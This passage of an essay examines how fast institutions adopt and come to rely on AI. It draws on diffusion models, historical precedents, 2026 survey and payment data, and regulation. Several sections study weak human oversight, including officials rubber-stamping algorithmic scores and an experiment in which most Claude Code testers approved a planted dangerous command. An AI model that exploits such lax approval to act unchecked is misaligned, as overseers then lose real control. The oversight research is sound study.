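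The formula treats r as constant, and the disagreement over AI is largely about whether it is. If better models make AI easier to adopt, as in the coupled hypothesis, r rises over time and a forecast based on the early years will underestimate how fast adoption proceeds. The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. A more general version includes a ceiling on adoption, which could be well below 100% if some organizations never find the technology worthwhile or the law forbids them to use it.

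More seriously, the curve counts adopters but doesn't measure how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic path once intensity of use is included. An office where one clerk consults a chatbot and an office that can't run without AI each count as one adopter. If every office took ten years to get from the first condition to the second, the reliance curve would have the same shape as the adoption curve but run ten years later.

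### Have the lags become shorter?

Economists usually use "adoption lag" to mean the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. This differs from the time institutions take to rely on a technology that already works, so "arrival lag" is a less confusing name. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the arrival lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies.

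Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this line of research to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, in 139 countries. They put the overall average at 41 years. Their averages for some individual technologies are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average arrival lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
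| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags have become shorter, especially for digital technologies. But solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still be slow to spread if it is expensive at first or needs a lot of new equipment. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries. The only technologies in their sample invented after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, and for those the data record how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

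*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries, rich and poor countries converged in how long new technologies took to arrive, while the gap in how intensively those technologies were used widened. AI products reach most countries with almost no lag, but this is weak evidence of how long a ministry will take to rely on one. Electrification and AT&T are better evidence of that than the internet's six years, even though they are much older.

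### Converting old organizations and replacing them

A technology can take over an industry even if few existing firms convert to it. According to Devine, few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and some older plants kept using electric motors to turn line shafts until the 1960s. Owners of new factories had nothing to write off and could design the building around unit drive, so electric utilities had more success selling to new plants than to firms that already generated their own power. In some places, small manufacturers that had rented space in a large building with power from a shared shaft became the utilities' main source of growth in demand.

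If new firms built around AI grow faster than old ones by a fixed rate r, the ratio of new to old output rises exponentially, so the new firms' market share also follows the logistic formula. Suppose they start with 1% of a market. They will reach half of it in 23 years if the ratio rises by about 22% a year (r = 0.2), and in less than 8 if it rises by about 82% a year (r = 0.6). The faster pace is plausible for software but hard to imagine for hospitals, which need buildings, licenses and patients' trust.

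Replacement also changes who can object. When an old firm converts, managers need help from its existing employees, so employees can bargain, delay the work or insist on keeping some decisions. A new firm that never hired them can win their employer's customers without their cooperation. People could therefore lose implicit control over part of the economy while most of its older firms remained as dependent on human staff as before.

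New competitors mostly can't replace government agencies. Taxpayers, for example, can't switch to a rival tax office with faster service. Governments can create new agencies or hire contractors, and a contractor built around AI could take over some functions quite quickly. But the existing agency usually keeps the legal authority, the records and the duty to answer for mistakes, so it still has to reorganize at least partly around AI. Revolution and conquest do replace whole states, but governments don't ordinarily modernize that way.

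AT&T's history is a useful guide to states because it also faced little competition. After a settlement with the Justice Department in 1913, it was effectively a regulated monopoly. Small independent companies had adopted automatic switching first, often in rural areas where they couldn't staff a switchboard all night, but AT&T had bought many of its rivals and refused to connect others to its network. It could convert slowly without much fear of losing customers to a dial-only competitor. Most government departments are in a similar position, and they usually lack AT&T's capital and engineers. If converting existing organizations is the slow route to adoption, people should keep their implicit control over the state longer than their control over competitive industries.

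### Where AI fits the precedents

The answer depends heavily on which precedent one chooses. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls electrification a good comparison for AI but would give equal weight to two others: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and the information-technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. In drawing his own analogy, David showed that computers and factory motors had spread at nearly identical rates, about 26% a year over comparable periods, but warned that such matches are probably coincidence. In his view, nothing about the path of a new technology is fixed in advance, because it depends on private decisions and public policy.

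AI does resemble earlier technologies in where people first use it. Factory owners began by attaching electric motors to their old shafts. Firms gave employees personal computers for the jobs that were easiest to change, and often used them mainly as terminals for the company's mainframe. David thought this improved individual documents and services but did little to change how groups worked together. A chatbot that helps an employee write the same reports for the same meetings fits this pattern.

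AI requires less new equipment from its users than factory electrification or dial service did. A firm can rent AI by the month and use it on computers it already owns, whereas unit drive needed several times as much motor capacity as group drive, and dial service needed a new telephone in every home. Data centers are enormously expensive, but the offices that use the model don't have to build them. A small office can also buy the same model as a large one, so the last adopters should lag less than they did at AT&T, unless fitting the model to each office's records remains costly.

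AI's generality could matter even more. Strowger's switch could connect a call but couldn't write a billing ticket or help a confused caller, so AT&T had to redesign everything the operator had done besides switching. A model that can read the same files as a clerk, write in the same language and answer the same questions can return work in a form people already use. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, that would make β smaller. If β falls from 0.15 to 0.05 in the earlier example, automating only the shared task lowers the cost from 0.95 to 0.90, and the firm no longer has to change everything at once. AI might also do part of the integration itself. AI's generality is the strongest reason to expect shorter adoption lags than in the past, and it gets stronger as models become more capable.

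Some of AT&T's obstacles would have remained no matter how capable the machine was. Regulators had to approve the new prices, and Congress held hearings where company executives faced the operators' union. A public agency has more constraints of this kind than a telephone company did, because a claimant may have a right to appeal to a person and a minister may have to defend the decision in parliament. A model can draft the reply to an appeal, but it can't by itself change who is legally required to decide the appeal.

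## What surveys and payment data show about AI use by late 2026

In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cited this finding in their original essay as evidence that millions of people can adopt a technology without using it much. The economists who ran the survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, have repeated it every quarter since. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted 6.3% of work hours, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The share of hours was 4.1% when that series began in 2024, so it has grown by about half in under two years.

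### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The largest survey of firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Allen 2026), reports that about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. The Bureau asks whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks. For the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

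The rate was 3.7% in September 2023, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services." A furniture maker whose office staff wrote advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The new question covers "any of its business functions," and the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 17%. Of the five large industries Allen examined, manufacturing had the largest relative increase (159%) and professional services the smallest (47%), as one would expect if many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the factory floor. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, a government shutdown also stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13, which makes the two series even harder to join.

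In the old series, big companies briefly appeared to be giving up on AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census numbers showing that use at companies with at least 250 employees had slipped to about 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, about 30% of these companies were using AI by February 2026 and 40.7% by early October.

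The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI," explains that this used to be called AI, and gives a new list of examples. The first two rounds with the new wording produced rates of 24.2% and 25.0%. The new name hasn't visibly changed the answers, though two rounds are too few to rule out a small effect.

Between the two wording changes, the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks. On a logistic curve, that pace gives an r of about 0.5, and AI use would take just under nine years to go from 10% to 90% of firms. The equivalent for electric motors in American factories was 31 years. However, the motor figures measured the share of factory power that came from electricity, which is close to a measure of reliance. A firm counts as an AI user if it used AI for anything at all in the past two weeks.

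The rise was fairly smooth, at about 0.3 percentage points per round, with no obvious jump after a major model release. Firms as a group also predicted the rise well. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed summarized. Both facts support the adoption hypothesis only weakly, because a better model could make existing users rely on AI much more without any new firms adopting it.

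### Why a quarter and three quarters can both be right

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms which of several AI technologies their firm was using. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. On average, 69% said their firm used at least one. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, with Germany at 65% and Britain at 71%. The American figure is far higher than the Census rate for American firms at the time, which was about 18%.

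Much of the gap comes from how surveys count large firms. The main Census figure counts each firm once, so a hairdresser with two employees counts as much as a national supermarket chain. The 78% figure weights firms by employment, so it estimates the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. The table combines Allen's figures on the size of American firms with the Census rates that Willison charted for the twelve weeks to October 4, 2026.

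| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by number of firms gives 23%, while weighting the same answers by employment gives 34%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Census Bureau and the University of Maryland, makes this adjustment properly for November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50% to 60%.

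That still leaves 32% well short of 78%. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the paper, says he gets rates of 50% to 70% when he looks only at larger firms in the sectors that use AI most. He thinks the executive surveys have a similar mix of firms. This explanation is only partly convincing, since Yotzov and colleagues report that their American panel closely matches the country's firms by industry.

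Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. The executives ticked items on a list that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and image creation, and a list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Counting only large language models lowers the American figure from 78% to 54%. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI.

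Payment records avoid survey errors caused by faulty memory or pride. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's September 2026 figure as 55.9%, based on data from more than 85,000 businesses. The St. Louis Fed now publishes the series, and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of "all businesses." That description is too strong because the data cover only Ramp customers, which are probably quicker than most firms to buy new software. The index also misses free tools and AI built into other products, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses. Still, Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* makes a fair point that the old Census question was too narrow.

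The consulting firm McKinsey reports the highest figure. In its May and June 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and it would be surprising if an organization that large didn't use AI in any function.

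The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a March 2026 household survey in which 55% of workers had ever used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Of those, 30% hadn't used it in the past week, so about 39% of all workers had. Bick and his colleagues got almost the same number from a different sample. Gallup found less frequent use when it surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. Half used AI at work, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

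### How much of the work AI does

Only about 13% of American workers used AI every day in the week before the Census household survey. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and that 28% didn't use it at all. But British executives' use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

Most of the growth in assisted hours seems to come from new users. In 2024, 28.2% of workers used generative AI in a given week and it assisted 4.1% of all work hours. If the users worked average hours, AI assisted about 15% of their time. The 2026 figures give about 16%. The time that workers say they save has risen from 1.6% to 2.2% of all hours, but per weekly user it has stayed at a little under 6%. So the typical user relied on AI about as much in 2026 as in 2024, even though the models had improved enormously. (An average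 can hide heavier use by experienced users if newcomers use AI lightly, which is likely.)

Bick and his colleagues also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks AI regularly helped with. They call the result "widespread" but "shallow" in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of people doing a task who use AI for it is above half in fewer than 3% of tasks, and it never exceeds 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job. An employer can't easily reorganize work around AI when there is no single step that everyone already uses it for.

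Firms' use of AI is similarly patchy. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds of users rely on it only to augment tasks, meaning that it helps employees do work they already did. Using the same Census data, Tabarrok (2026) found in *AI and Employment* that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI. Another 15% had trained their staff, and 15% had built new workflows.

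About a tenth of firms using AI said it had taken over tasks that employees used to do. Within that group, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. About 18% of American firms use AI, so if a tenth of them belong to this group, 7.1% of the group is only about one American firm in 800.

The best evidence on work that people have handed over to AI comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026. Of these, 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The survey covered ten common tasks, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. In most cases AI did only part of the task, and even among people who design software, only 10% had handed AI all or nearly all of that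 work.

Respondents used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% with no changes. Epoch points out that light editing doesn't prove the output was good. It could also mean that people have stopped checking carefully, which matters more for human influence than the number of tasks they use AI for.

### From wide use to reliance

A rough calculation shows how wide use can go with little reliance. Suppose that

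reliance = firms × hours × decisions,

where "firms" is the share of the workforce at firms that use AI, "hours" is the share of work hours at those firms that AI assists, and "decisions" is the share of decisions in those hours that people leave to AI.

The executive survey puts "firms" at 78% for the United States. AI assists 6.3% of all work hours, so if all of those hours are at firms that use AI, "hours" is 6.3% / 78%, or about 8%. None of the surveys measures "decisions," so the 10% used here is purely an assumption. The result is

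0.78 × 0.08 × 0.10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6% of decisions.

With the lower estimate of 34% for "firms," the hours would be more concentrated, at about 19%, and estimated reliance would still be 0.6%. The disputed number of firms using AI therefore makes almost no difference to this estimate, but what people do with the output makes a large difference. If they leave decisions to AI only as often as they use its output unchanged (6%), reliance is about 0.4%. If every output with no more than minor edits counts as a decision left to AI (66%), reliance is about 4%.

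The 0.6% estimate concerns outputs rather than decisions, and some decisions matter far more than others. Because it is an economy-wide average, a few institutions could still rely on AI almost entirely. It also leaves out decisions that AI makes with no person involved, since workers report only on their own hours.

### Jobs and labor's share of income

If employers needed people much less, employment or pay should eventually fall, but so far the effects are small. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. These are presumably percentages of the firms using AI, because in the earlier round 5.4% reported a change, while only about 5% of all firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives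 also saw no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89% saw none on productivity.

Job cuts were rare, but Bonney and colleagues found that they were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. Once they accounted for those two factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts. This is a correlation, and a firm planning layoffs may reorganize for other reasons. But it fits the claim that people lose implicit control when an institution reorganizes around AI rather than when its staff start using chatbots.

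A change in who gets hired may also not show up in total employment. Sampled British firms that expected AI to reduce their employment thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16% in the most exposed occupations. But Danish records through 2024 showed effects close to zero.

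Surveys of employers also leave out businesses with no employees. Haltiwanger reports a dramatic rise in applications to start one-person businesses, and he is still testing his hypothesis that AI does the work their support staff would otherwise do. If he is right, part of AI's effect on jobs is that new businesses never hire these staff, which no existing firm would report.

Executives expect more change soon. On average, they predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same question expect AI to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and staffing have been quite accurate, but those forecasts covered only one year and didn't involve a technology changing this fast.

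These predictions also give a rough idea of how much AI could be lowering labor's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60% of GDP in the United States. The labor share is the average wage divided by output per worker. Executives think AI has raised output per worker by about 0.3% over three years. Even if none of that gain went into wages, the labor share would have fallen only from 60% to 59.8%. American executives expect a gain of about 2.25% over the next three years, which on the same assumption would lower the share to 58.7%. Recessions and changes in the mix of industries can easily move the labor share that much, so AI's effect on it would be very hard to detect for now.

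### Which measures could reveal a loss of influence

Counts of adopters can't show a loss of human influence, because they don't measure how much each adopter relies on AI. Once nearly every firm reports using AI, the count will stop rising even if reliance keeps growing. According to Human Progress, Gallup found that 47% of employees in the second quarter of 2026 said their organization had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier, but "integrated" can mean little more than buying everyone a license.

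Assisted hours are a better guide in the early stages but could be badly misleading later. Suppose clerks at a benefits office use AI to help decide claims for half their working hours. The office then lets the system decide claims overnight and moves the clerks to the reception desk. AI-assisted hours fall to zero when the clerks lose their say in the decisions.

Employment and labor's share of income would fall if workers lost economic influence, but only after employers had learned to do without them. Epoch's question about editing is more useful where people keep their jobs but merely approve what the system produces, especially if researchers also planted errors to see whether anyone still caught them.

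The Census Bureau's questions about reorganization come closest to measuring integration. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, report that the latest supplement covers 15 business functions and asks about changes to training, workflows and technology. A rising share of firms that had rebuilt their workflows would be a much better warning than a rising share that used AI. But the Bureau runs the supplement only occasionally, and because it surveys businesses, it leaves out ministries and armies.

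A direct measure would test whether people can still change the outcome. Researchers could ask how often staff overrule the AI and whether their decisions stand, how many employees could still do the work without AI, and whether the organization could operate for a week with the AI switched off. In September 2026 the Census Bureau sought comments on new questions about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The same survey could ask whether a business could operate for a week without AI.

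## Laws, liability and licences that slow adoption, and governments that speed it up

In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic can renew a patient's prescription without a doctor. Utah was the first US state to allow this (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal regulator signaled that it wouldn't intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*). The waiver removed a legal limit without making the chatbot more capable, and the chatbot began doing work that doctors had done before.

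The law, then, was holding back AI prescription renewals in Utah. Whether other legal limits would hold back much more capable AI depends on how they work and why lawmakers imposed them.

### Bans

The EU's AI Act bans nine practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, which covers apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026. Most of these bans concern what a system is for, so better AI doesn't weaken the case for them, and a more accurate social-scoring system might well be worse.

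School bans affect far more people but may not last as long. In September 2026, New York City barred students through eighth grade from using generative AI in class for the school year. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that the ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrollment. Los Angeles stopped all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Both districts had also banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but were backing away from those bans within about eight months. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition if they try to back away again.

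The school bans also do little to limit the districts' own dependence on AI. A coalition of New York parents, teachers and students complains that the city's policy puts few restrictions on staff. A district could use AI to plan lessons and evaluate teachers while keeping it away from children.

### Approval before use

A regulator can also keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for many medical devices but hasn't settled how to treat generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI devices before sale and monitoring them afterward. One idea is to require makers to show that some of these devices can do their clinical tasks competently (PYMNTS, *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). By November, patients, providers and companies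 had sent in hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Some legal experts doubt that the agency has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

A competence test would no longer hold back AI once the AI could pass it. The US government may allow AI into use even before then. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondhand account, describes the FDA as letting medical AI reach patients first, with its safety to be proven later.

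The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also allow uses under certain conditions. They cover AI that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets credit and essential public services, so they would probably apply to a benefits office that used AI to decide claims. Most of these rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

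One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies had published one standard by then and were still developing the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says the EU mostly bought itself time, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real."

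Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to change slowly, and regulators are institutions too. A slow regulator delays adoption if products need approval before use, but gives companies more time to spread their products if they can sell them until new rules apply. The EU's delay may even encourage companies to hurry. According to Modulos, a compliance-software company, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must eventually comply.

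### Liability for harm

Liability law lets organizations use AI but makes someone pay when it causes harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation among the overlapping guardrails against irresponsible use in medicine.

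A simple calculation shows how this brake responds to better AI. Suppose a decision costs $20 if an employee makes it and $1 if AI does, and each serious mistake costs the firm $10,000 in damages. If employees make one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions, the average total cost per decision is

$20 + $10,000 / 1,000 = $30.

If AI makes one in 200, its total cost is

$1 + $10,000 / 200 = $51,

so the firm keeps its employees. Once AI makes only one in 1,000, its total cost falls to $11. The two options cost the same when AI makes 2.9 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, almost three times as many as the employees. Liability can therefore stop discouraging the use of AI before AI is as careful as people, provided that AI is much cheaper.

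Real damages are less predictable, and a firm may avoid even a small risk of ruin if it can't buy insurance. But liability could eventually speed up adoption. If AI became clearly better than doctors at reading scans, patients might sue a hospital for not using it.

### Licenses and crew rules

Licensing laws reserve certain work for qualified people. American states generally forbid anyone without a license from practicing law on behalf of others, and a computer program can't join the bar, however capable it is. By contrast, a Federal Trade Commission order finalized in February 2025 restricts what DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer," can claim. The company can't say that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence. Good test results could satisfy the order, but the program still couldn't get a license.

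US aviation rules also require at least two pilots on airline flights. European regulators have considered letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, but a study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that this couldn't be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls in today's cockpits. That finding would be less persuasive if a future cockpit could land the plane safely after a pilot collapsed, though passengers might still want two pilots.

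A government can waive a license requirement even when the profession objects. Utah did so for its AI prescription renewal program, which the state's medical board wants stopped. In October 2026, Utah also authorized AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. This time, doctors must review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

### What a human signature is worth

Requiring a person to decide or sign can keep a human in the role however capable AI becomes, but that person's control may be only nominal, because they can approve whatever the system proposes.

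Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Another 14 emphasize human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

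A rule about "solely" automated decisions, read literally, no longer applies once a clerk clicks "approve." Courts and regulators have tried to close this gap. Britain's data regulator says that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't exempt it from Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But it is hard to prove that an official who was free to refuse never really considered doing so.

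Polish job centers closely resembled the imaginary benefits office. From 2014 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. The algorithm was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks instead treated the computer as the decision-maker, though others used its result as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the applicant.

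Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can overrule its scores but accept them about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure. A judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed. The program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Spain announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025.

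A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that officers had stopped thinking, because careful officers would also accept nearly all the scores of a program that was nearly always right. Planting an error is a better test. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

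Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automated check to replace manual approval. The testers also weren't risking their own code. But if reviewers elsewhere did no better, a system that got 5% of its decisions wrong would still get about 4.3% wrong after human review.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They seem to pay more attention to one substantial choice than to many small ones. This suggests that a rule requiring human sign-off would work better if it applied to an agency's policy on claims rather than to each claim.

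Judges defer to algorithms much less. In one US city between 2016 and 2020, bail judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In the first randomized field trial of such a tool, judges followed its advice 70% of the time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice in courts, found no evidence of over-reliance, and one study it covers found the advice became less influential over time.

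Judges may be unusual because they have more independence than clerks or police officers. Their tools are also fairly crude. Six common pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Judges would have less reason to overrule a much better system.

Automated advice also influences judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what a judge risks in making a decision, presumably because a decision that followed the advice is easier to defend if the defendant commits another crime.

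Overruling a system often makes the results worse. In the bail study, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have if it had released the same share of defendants. In the published version, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Both results give governments an argument for removing the human, because officials add little if they approve everything and do harm if they overrule the system badly. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default in place of manual approval. A benefits ministry could use the same reasoning to remove its clerks. But that would also end the clerks' implicit control, which doesn't depend on their judging claims better than the software.

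### The tilt between workers and AI

Some laws speed up adoption by making people more expensive to employ. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers face minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income taxes on human labor, while AI operates in "a regulatory vacuum with few equivalent restrictions or costs." Their point about cost is still sound, but "vacuum" is too strong now that the EU has banned some AI practices and set dates for other rules.

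US employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, so a worker with a $60,000 salary costs at least $64,590. An AI service that did the same work for $62,000 would be cheaper than the worker, but only because of the tax. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that effective US tax rates were 25.5% to 33.5% on labor but only about 5% on software and equipment. A firm that rents AI isn't buying equipment, but it may get some of the benefit of the lower tax rate through lower prices.

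Employment protection can slow AI adoption or speed it up. Rules that make dismissals difficult slow established firms that want to replace their staff, but they also give new firms a reason not to hire people. This difference between established and new firms probably matters most in ordinary office work, where firms need no licence or approval to use AI.

### Governments that want faster adoption

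China has the most explicit adoption targets. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. On a logistic curve, going from 70% to 90% in three years requires

r = (ln 9 − ln(7/3)) / 3 ≈ 0.45,

which is close to the 0.5 implied by the recent growth in AI use among American firms. China's targets are therefore more remarkable for the level they set for 2027 than for the growth they require afterward. Like the Census Bureau's count, they measure use rather than reliance. Officials under pressure to meet a target may install agents that nobody relies on, or they may push AI into decisions before anyone has worked out how to check it.

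The US government has put more effort into removing obstacles. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan said the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially by large established organizations, rather than a shortage of models or tools, which is essentially the adoption hypothesis. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office told agencies to remove barriers to their own use of AI but kept requirements for testing and human oversight where AI could seriously affect people.

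The European Commission presents even the AI Act as part of a package that is also meant to increase AI uptake and investment. Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI will probably adopt it at different speeds. Jedlička lists this "multi-speed diffusion" among the social processes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment neglect.

### Which brakes would hold against much better AI

Approval rules and liability depend on how safe AI is, so they should weaken as AI improves. The two-pilot rule probably should too, since regulators defend it mainly on safety grounds. If lawmakers respond to better models by letting agencies delegate more decisions, that is a slow form of the coupled hypothesis, because regulators need time to collect evidence and rewrite rules.

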